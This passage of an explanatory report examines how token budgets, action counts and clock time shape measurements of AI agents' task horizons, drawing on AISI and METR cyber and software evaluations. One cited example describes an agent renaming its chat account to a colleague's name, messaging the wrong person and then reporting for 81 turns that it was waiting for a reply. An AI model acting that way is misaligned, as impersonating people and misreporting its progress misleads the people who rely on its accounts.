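Scores on the software benchmarks rose little because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of this research, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores barely rose with a budget 600 times larger, perhaps because an agent can't run a test to check medical advice. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

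These gains are easier to achieve in a test than in use. The study counts a run as successful once the agent submits a correct answer, even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one, so measured success can never fall as the budget grows. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success was lower on most benchmarks. Their method is better suited to software with good tests, where the user can recognise a correct answer, than to medical advice.

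The remaining two benchmarks cover cybersecurity, where the gains from large budgets are clearest. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of between five and six points per doubling.

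Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found the same pattern on much longer tasks. They tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks built for agents to attack, known as cyber ranges. One was a company network that took 32 steps to compromise, and the other was an industrial control system that took seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Newer models also did more with the same budget. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22, or about 6 of the 14 hours the researchers estimated an expert would need for the whole attack.

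AISI later estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete that range, and found that no model could complete it on a budget below 30 million tokens. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both of these newer models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had solved a harder range, AISI's hardest, in every completed run.

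### How the tokens needed rise with human time

A fixed budget affects long tasks most, because they need more tokens. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one, and compared that number with the human-expert time. The fitted relation is a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human-expert time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

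Doubling the human time therefore multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2. AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week-long task billions. This implies much faster growth than the fitted power law. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so the power law predicts 18 to 60 times as many tokens, while the rule of thumb suggests about a thousand times as many.

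The mismatch may arise because the rule of thumb describes typical runs, while the fit describes the runs that used the fewest tokens. The fit may also be too shallow. It includes only tasks that some agent solved within its budget, so a task that needs 200 million tokens can't appear in data from runs capped at 10 million. The missing tasks are probably mostly long. A forecaster who uses the relation to estimate how many tokens month-long projects need is relying on the part of the range with the least data.

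The relation is also too loose to predict the tokens for a single task. AISI acknowledges a lot of variation around the line, and Bai and colleagues found only a modest rank correlation (0.32) between experts' estimates of the human time for a repair and the tokens that agents used. About 11% of the repairs estimated to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average repair estimated to take under 15 minutes. Most repairs in the study fall within a narrow range of human times, where differences between individual tasks can easily hide the trend. The agents also predicted their own token use poorly. Their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the actual counts and were usually too low.

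### AISI's cyber horizon and its 2.5-million-token cap

AISI tracks progress in cybersecurity with a horizon much like METR's, but at an 80% success rate and with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens per task. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AISI timed experts on just over a third of them and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 16 minutes.

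AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. It retains the cap because it keeps results for old and new models comparable, and because without it the newest models would succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for models since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

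By then the tasks were too easy even with the cap. Only six took human experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The sixth task shows that a token cap can make a model look less capable than it is.

AISI later estimated horizons at several token budgets. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the frontier horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. The calendar dates and human times were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the budget.

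The larger budget makes progress look faster because newer models gain more from it. McFadyen and colleagues found that successive generations improved mainly by solving tasks that earlier models could not and by solving tasks more reliably. Token efficiency improved on only four of the six benchmarks in that analysis. A measurement with a tight budget misses many of the hard tasks that newer models can now complete, but a model's capped horizon can still grow simply because the model uses tokens more efficiently.

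The 14-hour estimate may lie beyond the data, because the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours when AISI first published the cyber trend. Any error in the estimate would also affect the steeper trend, because the frontier model is the last point on the trend line. Other evidence supports the direction of the effect. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research, which also measures cyber horizons, raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

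Tokens are clearly not the only constraint on the horizon. Increasing the budget 20-fold made the measured horizon six or seven times as long, whereas AISI's power law would imply at least a 20-fold increase if tokens were the only constraint. A small budget can be adequate for some purposes. When AISI matched openly downloadable models with earlier closed ones of similar cyber ability, it got the same matches at 2.5 million tokens as at 50 million.

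METR's software trend is probably less sensitive to the budget than AISI's cyber trend. Kwa and colleagues set their limits high enough for success rates to level off, and exceeding the usual budgets on software benchmarks brought only small gains. But that evidence comes mostly from tasks of a few hours. AISI cites MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models could not.

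### Cumulative tokens as an axis

When the model is fixed, cumulative token count is a good way to compare how different systems use it. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated research systems by their cumulative input and output tokens, with budgets of up to a billion tokens. Clock time would have mixed the speed of the model with the time taken to test its programs, and would have favoured systems that run many agents at once. Another laboratory with the same model and settings can repeat a 700-million-token experiment on slower hardware and expect similar results.

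Plotting results against token budget is useful partly because the best system can change as the budget grows. On four long software projects, the researchers' own system was behind the best of its rivals at 175 million tokens and ahead at 700 million, so an evaluator who stopped at the smaller budget would have picked the wrong system for the larger one. Most of these comparisons rest on one run per system, since a single run can cost thousands of dollars, but all four projects showed the same reversal.

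Even here, token counts measure resource use and are a poor guide to how much the system achieved. In one run of a rival system, the last improvement came at 231 million tokens. The agents then kept declaring their solution optimal as the total rose to a billion, so more than three-quarters of the tokens produced no improvement.

The token axis is much less useful for comparing models across generations. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) points out that if each new model needed a fixed fraction of the previous model's expenditure, that fraction would summarise progress. METR sees reason to doubt this, because new models often reach scores that would have been almost impossible for earlier ones at any expenditure. Two models can't be compared by token count on a task that only one of them can do. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly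 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance eventually levels off as models use more tokens in every release period, but at a larger number of tokens for later models. A budget that was ample in 2024 may therefore be too small today. If a forecaster keeps it fixed, the measured trend can slow even when models are improving as fast as before.

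### Choosing a budget and checking whether it is binding

The right budget depends on the purpose of the forecast. To find the most a model can do, a forecaster should raise the budget until success stops rising, or as far as money allows. A smaller budget is enough for comparing models, provided it is the same for all of them and leaves some tasks unsolved. For a trend, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a wide shared range of budgets. Even two horizons for each model, for example at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, would show how much the doubling time depends on the budget.

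For a buyer, Irregular proposes looking for the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The calculation works in tokens too. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks (invented figures):

| Budget per attempt | Successes | Tokens used in all | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 98 million | 20 million |
| 4 million | 40 | 320 million | 8 million |
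| 20 million | 50 | 1,200 million | 24 million |

The 4-million-token budget uses the fewest tokens per success, because raising it to 20 million adds only ten successes while the failed runs use far more tokens. AISI found curves of this shape on its own difficult tasks. But the 4-million-token budget misses those ten successes, so it is the wrong choice for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve.

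Evaluators can compare token budgets without rerunning the experiment at each one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, recommends checking which completed runs would still have succeeded under a lower limit. This removes the random differences between separate runs. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with the budget, while on a set of defensive investigations the runs that used more tokens did not necessarily score better. METR adds that the method works only if agents would have behaved the same way under the lower limit. An agent that can see its remaining budget, as in *Agent in a Bottle*, may plan differently when that budget is smaller.

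The easiest sign that a token budget is limiting an agent's performance is a high share of failed runs that reach it. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, about 34% of TerminalBench runs without feedback used up their tokens. The figure was below 8% on the other four benchmarks in the main experiment, because most runs ended when the agent began repeating its answers. Reaching the limit suggests that the budget is too small but doesn't prove it, since an agent that is making no progress will use up any budget.

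A better check is whether successes are still arriving near the limit. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with

g = (success at the full budget − success at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below 1 as a plateau. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten on AISI's short cyber tasks at 50 million.

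The threshold is very strict for samples of this size. A g of 1 means that the last doubling of the budget added 0.3 percentage points. With five runs on each of 100 tasks, that is one or two extra successes. With FrontierMath's 12 problems, a single late success exceeds the threshold. An evaluator should therefore report the number of late successes alongside g.

When the result is unclear, the most direct test is to give the agent several times the budget on the tasks where it ran out of tokens. If it still fails, the original budget was probably adequate for that model. The next model may need more, so the evaluator should repeat the check for each new model before adding it to the trend.

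## Counting the agent's actions

Some evaluators limit how many actions an agent can take, such as commands, clicks and calls to a search tool, instead of how many tokens it can use. Actions are easy to count, and they suggest a simple explanation of why agents fail at long tasks: every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. But the number of steps in a task depends heavily on the agent's tools.

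### How tools change the count

Suppose the shop wants to mark 50 products as sold out. An agent using the shop's web page clicks a box beside each product, which takes 50 clicks. An agent with access to the database can do the same job with one script.

Models differ in how much they use each of these methods. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using evidence from emails and bank records. On these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to other software. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and another 37% on the visible interface. According to *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026), agents often type a long web address or command where a person would navigate through the interface.

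The count also depends on how many actions the scaffold allows in one turn, in which the model receives the current state of the environment and responds with one or more actions. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 calls in 318 turns when it could make only one tool call per turn, and 597 calls in 161 turns when it could group its calls. An evaluator who reports "steps" therefore needs to say whether they are calls or turns.

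### The actions a task requires and the actions an agent takes

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company took 98 actions and never copied the code it was looking for. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find the code, but it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

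*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) divided 305 computer tasks into subgoals. Agents took an average of 6.2 steps on the subgoals they completed and 18.7 on those where they made progress but did not finish. A forecaster who measures task length by the number of actions taken would therefore record the failures as the longest tasks. Leaving out failed runs avoids this, but it also leaves out the tasks too hard for today's agents.

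An evaluator can estimate how many actions a task requires by having a person do it and recording each step. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) did this for an earlier set of desktop tasks and found that the leading agents' runs were 2.7 to 4.3 times longer than necessary. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), people needed an average of 5.6 steps for simple office tasks and 41.4 for complex ones. Anthropic's agent took 3.3 times as many steps as people on the simple tasks and 2.1 times as many on the complex ones, while OpenAI's took 1.9 and 1.2 times as many. But on METR's software tasks, agents tend to take fewer actions than people.

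The number of actions in a recorded human route doesn't depend on which agent is tested, so it can serve as a measure of the task. But it reflects only one route, taken with one set of tools. Similarly, the count of 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a company network depends on how its designers divided up the attack.

### How small errors compound

Suppose that an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, that the steps are independent and that any mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes n steps with probability

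P(success) = pⁿ

Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the 50% horizon, counted here in steps:

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step (p) | 50% horizon (steps) | 80% horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Improving single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of the tasks an agent can complete. The next two doublings require 99.75% and then 99.875%. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while a chart of step accuracy looks almost flat.

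Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, then tested long execution with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Under the formula, a horizon of 15 turns means an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. Qwen3-32B had started well above that, so its accuracy must have declined during the task.

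To find out why, the researchers changed the record of earlier turns shown to the models. With an entirely correct record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted, the more new mistakes the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and increasing model size did not eliminate it. Models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

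In another test, the models received many words at once, and the researchers measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. So both were more than 99.8% accurate per step, but GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long.

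These 2025 results come from a narrow task. Real work offers many possible actions and often more than one correct plan, and Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Evidence from more varied work is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models and concluded that success falls faster than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B, for example, completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, for which the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%. But the average for all ten models fell only from 76% to 50%, and the formula applied to that average predicts 34%, so some models probably did much better than predicted.

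### Errors that an agent repairs

The formula treats every mistake as fatal, but a programmer who mistypes a command usually sees the error message and tries again. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its mistakes before they do lasting damage, the 50% horizon becomes approximately

n₅₀ ≈ 0.69 / ((1 − p)(1 − r))

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes has a horizon of about 690 steps. An agent that repairs none would need an error rate of 0.1% to have the same horizon. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that agents fail long tasks mainly because they do not find and correct their first error, and that the number of errors matters less.

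Wang and colleagues provide some support for this. They used a language model to trace where the error began in 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. Half of the errors began in the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover and go on to succeed. But the agents tested on *OSWORLD 2.0* also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

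### Ord's half-life

To use the step formula on a real task, a forecaster needs to know how many steps the task has. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided this problem by replacing steps with minutes of human-expert time. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

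Here t is the task's human-expert time and h is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, borrowed the idea from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live and machines last. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The result is the same whether an hour's work is divided into six ten-minute parts or sixty one-minute parts.

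The model fixes the ratios between an agent's horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon is 0.32 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. Ord found that his curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's logistic curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. His curve fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

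### Hamilton's falling failure rate

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as the task goes on:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s sets the length of task the agent can manage, and the shape κ sets how the failure rate changes during a task. When κ is 1, the rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's. When κ is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in each later minute. Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model. The best models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for people. Better models had longer scales but not consistently different shapes.

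Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted in February 2026 that his constant rate was probably wrong. He puts the typical shape for AI agents at about 0.6. On a Weibull curve the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is

(ln 0.8 / ln 0.5)^(1/κ)

which is about 0.15 when κ is 0.6. GPT-5 offers a comparison. In August 2025 METR estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

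| Curve | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the 50% horizon is 2 h 17 min | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 0.28 | 39 minutes | 74 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 0.15 | 21 minutes | 7 seconds |
| METR's 2025 estimates for GPT-5 | 0.18 | 25 minutes | – |

GPT-5's ratio corresponds to a shape of about 0.67, much closer to Hamilton's curve than to a constant rate. But the 95% interval around the 25-minute estimate runs from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes the predictions of all three curves. The estimate comes from METR's logistic curve, so it is not an independent check on the shape. It also falls in the flat part of Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve, where horizons are hard to estimate precisely.

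The choice of curve matters most to someone who needs high reliability. One curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed 99% of the time on two-minute tasks, while another predicts that success rate only on seven-second tasks. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve on 14 models, and each fitted seven better. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and a forecaster should not calculate one from a 50% horizon.

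### Why the measured rate may fall

The failure rate can appear to fall even when it is constant within every task, so a falling rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more dependable as they work. Hamilton suggests that the fall does reflect success in overcoming problems, and that people's lower shape parameter reflects better error correction.

In an invented example, half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent completes 55% of two-hour tasks, 38% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, a 55% success rate at two hours would imply 30% at four hours and 9% at eight. The agent's rates at those lengths are higher because nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones. The pooled results would therefore show a failure rate that falls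 during a task, although the agent never becomes more reliable as it works.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes it precise and concludes that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't distinguish a change within tasks from a difference between them. Tasks do differ, since GPT-5 consistently succeeds on some tasks near its horizon and consistently fails on others. Settling the question requires records of when agents go wrong during a run.

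Errors in the human times can also lower the measured shape. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of individual baseliners' times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. These errors make the success curve look flatter than it is, which lowers 80% horizons and, for the strongest models, raises 50% horizons. When METR made a rough correction for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and the 80% horizon rose from about 1 hour 10 minutes to 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon therefore rose from 0.10 to 0.17.

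A few failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. An unusual ratio between the two horizons may therefore come from failures on very easy tasks and have little to do with how the agent handles long ones.

### More turns without more completed tasks

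*OSWORLD 2.0* shows that the number of actions an agent takes may indicate little about whether it succeeds. The benchmark's median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. The researchers tested models from mid-2026 with a limit of 500 turns. They counted a task as completed only if the agent met every requirement, but also gave partial scores.

| Model and setting | Tasks completed | Partial score | Tool calls per task | Turns per task |
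|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, grouped calls | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single calls | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, grouped calls | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single calls | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 |
| GPT-5.5, grouped calls | 13.0% | 49.5% | 150 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single calls | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | 253 |
| MiniMax M3, single calls | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | 327 |

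The researchers conclude that taking more turns does not lead to completing more tasks. MiniMax M3 took more than three times as many turns as the best agent and completed less than a quarter as many tasks, but a weak model may take many turns because it is failing. Comparing the two settings of Opus 4.7 is fairer because the model is the same, and the agent completed more tasks in one setting with half the turns it took in the other. Grouping may have helped partly by letting the agent fit more work within the 500-turn limit.

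Changing the limit for a single model is a more direct test. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 turns. It used only 95 turns on average, so most of its runs probably ended before reaching even the lowest limit. A higher limit can't help an agent that stops early with the task unfinished, and the researchers found that agents often submitted their work without checking it.

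Human-expert time predicted the number of turns better than it predicted success. Agents averaged fewer than about 150 turns on 21% of the tasks that take people under 30 minutes, and on none of the tasks that take over two hours. The strongest models' completion rates also fell, from 20–24% on tasks under 45 minutes to zero on tasks over 163 minutes. But judged by partial scores, 44% of the tasks under 30 minutes were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. For example, a person can close a moving pop-up in a moment, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots may click where the pop-up used to be.

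The results also show why forecasters shouldn't infer per-step accuracy from a completion rate. Opus 4.8's completion rate of 20.6% implies an accuracy of 98.5% per step if a step is a turn and 99.7% if it is a tool call, so the implied error rate differs almost fivefold for the same runs. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which they aren't. Tasks have 27 scored requirements on average, and if Opus 4.8 had met each one independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed fewer than one task in a million.

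### Using an action count

An action count is most useful when the model, the tools and the definition of an action stay the same. A developer can then use it to see whether a new scaffold removes wasted steps, provided the success rate doesn't fall. A supervisor can also use it to spot a stuck agent. If an agent usually completes a kind of subgoal in six steps and has already taken twenty, the supervisor has good reason to check the run.

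Turns are a better count than tool calls when the environment changes while the agent works. Each turn adds a delay between what the agent sees and what it does, and the screen can change during that delay. The number of turns is therefore more useful for judging whether an agent can handle a live booking page.

Trends in the number of actions across model generations are hard to interpret because developers change the tools and the grouping of calls along with the models. A falling count could mean that agents have become more efficient, switched from clicking to writing scripts, or started giving up sooner. Counting actions also gives each one equal weight, however much harm it could do. The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions, but only two of them, changing the name and messaging the wrong colleague, affected anything outside the agent.

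## Timing the agent's run by the clock

Two runs with the same number of actions can take very different amounts of time, because one action might open a file and another might train a machine learning model for six hours. Clock time captures this difference, and nobody has to decide what counts as a step. But it depends on the speed of the computers that run the agent and its tools, and sometimes on how quickly people answer the agent.

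### Where the time goes

The clock time of a run has four main parts: generating tokens, waiting for tools and experiments, waiting for people, and pauses the agent requests, such as to let a web page load. On the midnight bug, an agent might spend most of its time writing and the rest running tests. If it has to wait an hour for the shop's manager to approve the repair, the run takes an hour longer, however fast the model is.

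Such delays affect evaluators too. METR estimates that the agent runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but the evaluation lasts at least a week, partly because staff have to restart broken runs and repair faulty tasks.

A faster model shortens only the time spent generating tokens. If generation takes up a fraction f of the run and becomes s times as fast, then

new time = old time × (f/s + 1 − f)

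Suppose that the second agent on the midnight bug spent 28 of its 35 minutes generating tokens and seven running tests. Another agent, which is building a sales forecast for the shop, also takes 35 minutes, but spends seven generating tokens and 28 waiting for a model to train. Tripling the speed of generation has very different effects on the two jobs (invented figures):

| Job | Share of time spent generating | Clock time before | Clock time after |
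|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the bug | 80% | 35 min | 16 min 20 s |
| Building the forecast | 20% | 35 min | 30 min 20 s |

The repair becomes 2.1 times as fast, but the forecast becomes only 1.15 times as fast. Even if generation took no time, the forecast would still take 28 minutes.

The formula assumes that the parts of the run do not overlap, which is wrong for an agent that writes its next program while the tests are running. It also assumes that the agent takes the same actions at the new speed.

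### Why METR does not report run times

METR publishes how hard a task each agent can complete, but not how long the agent takes. It explains that the time varies greatly with the agent's set-up and with the inference provider (the company that runs the model on its computers). Two providers can run the same open model at different speeds, and one provider can run it more slowly when its servers are busy. A trend in clock time would therefore reflect changes in chips and demand as well as improvements in the models.

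METR says that agents are typically several times faster than humans, partly because many of them write code much faster and take fewer actions. But this covers only the tasks they complete, and "several times" could mean three or ten, which is too vague to convert a time horizon into a delivery date.

### Timing desktop agents under the same conditions

A fair comparison of speed has to keep everything except the agent the same. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They tested 56 configurations on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks. Each configuration combined a model, a scaffold and a setting for how much the model reasons. To save time and money, they used 50 of OSWorld's 295 tasks, chosen so that the scores would resemble those on the full set.

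The timer starts when the agent receives its instruction and stops when it finishes or reaches its limit. It excludes time spent preparing the computer, waiting for a free machine and scoring the result. The software records how long it takes to carry out each action and return a screenshot, and the researchers call the sum of these times "environment time". This includes any pauses the agent asks for, which the software also logs separately. The rest is "agent time", which covers reading the input, generating tokens and network delays.

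The average time per task ranged from 74 to 752 seconds. Accuracy explains little of this range. Kimi K3, an open model, scored the same as GPT-6 Astra when both used high or maximum reasoning, but took 4.4 times as long.

At low reasoning settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 86 seconds per task and scored 87.6%, while Astra averaged 90 seconds and scored 90.8%. To remove differences in how fast the providers' computers were, Aggarwal and colleagues also calculated how long each run would have taken if every model generated 100 tokens per second:

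adjusted time = environment time + tokens generated / 100

Astra is faster than Opus on this measure. It generated 1,579 tokens per task and had 13.8 seconds of environment time, so its adjusted time is about 30 seconds. Opus generated 1,795 tokens per task, which adds only two seconds to the generation time, but it sent its actions in 14 batches per task, compared with six for Astra. If each batch took the same time for both agents, Opus's adjusted time would be about 51 seconds.

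Most of Astra's adjusted lead therefore probably comes from sending fewer batches, and its size depends on the test software. Aggarwal and colleagues found that two common systems for running such tests wait a fixed two seconds after every action, which accounts for most of the delay. A shorter wait would reduce the lead.

The adjusted times also don't predict how long a run would take, because they leave out reading and network delays. Astra's real agent time, which includes those delays, was 76 seconds, or about 21 tokens per second. An adjusted time is closer to a token count with some time added for each batch of actions. A forecaster who wants to remove the effect of hardware could use cumulative tokens instead.

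The original four-second difference between Opus and Astra is too small for us to infer much about their general speed. Astra's average varied by about two seconds between repeated evaluations. When the researchers used the 50 tasks to estimate a model's average time on all 295, the estimates were off by 31 seconds on average.

### When faster parts make a slower run

Aggarwal and colleagues also built a version of the test software that returns a screenshot within milliseconds. They ran Astra five times with the normal delays and five times with the fast version.

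| Average seconds per task | Normal delays | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent time | 75.7 | 93.9 |
| Pauses the agent asked for | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Other environment time | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| Total | 89.5 | 99.0 |

Subtracting the saving would have predicted a total of about 77 seconds, but the runs became slower because the screenshots arrived before the programs had responded. In one case, Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested another 5.8 seconds later. The researchers conclude that current models cannot use such fast responses effectively, so a model trained with them might save the time that Astra lost.

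A model that reasons more may finish sooner, even though it generates more tokens. Raising the reasoning setting of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium made it generate 2.6 times as many tokens per task, but cut its average time from 492 to 268 seconds and raised its score from 34% to 58%. At the low setting, it repeated actions that did not work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations.

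The scaffold also affects how long a run takes. GPT-5.6 Luna took 74 seconds per task at low reasoning when the researchers called it directly, and 145 seconds in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, where it scored 14 points higher. Limiting Astra to one action per response, at its highest reasoning setting, raised its time from 127 to 183 seconds without changing its score.

On these short desktop tasks, Astra took 90 seconds, not much less than the published human time for OSWorld of about 112 seconds, although the human figure comes from a larger set of tasks. Astra's advantage was much greater on OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. At high reasoning, Astra averaged 15 minutes per task and a partial score of 75%. So a forecaster can't apply the ratio of human to agent time from one kind of task to another.

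### Time allowed and time used

Evaluators often describe a long test by its time limit, but agents may stop well before it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven models 36 AI research and engineering tasks, such as improving a model's training or speeding up a program for graphics chips. Each task had a time limit of between 2 and 12 hours, and each model attempted it three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 66 minutes per task and GPT-5.5 averaged 70, both little more than half of the shortest limit.

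Li and colleagues suggest that these agents often finish before making full use of their time. GPT-5.5 stopped early but still scored close to the leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, on the best of three attempts at each task (0.77 against 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1). The gap was wider on the average attempt (0.66 against 0.74), so some of GPT-5.5's runs may have ended when more work would have helped. A longer time limit would not fix that, because the agent was not using the time it already had.

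Every agent took longer to develop models than to do any other kind of work in the study, probably because training runs take time whichever agent starts them. Clock time also had little relation to token use. Gemini used almost twice as many tokens as GPT-5.5 in slightly less time.

Unlike a token budget, a clock limit can distort a comparison between models if one model's provider is slow. That model's agent can try fewer ideas before time runs out, so its score falls even if its ideas are good. Li and colleagues caution that the clock times in their study depend on the limits and infrastructure.

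### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

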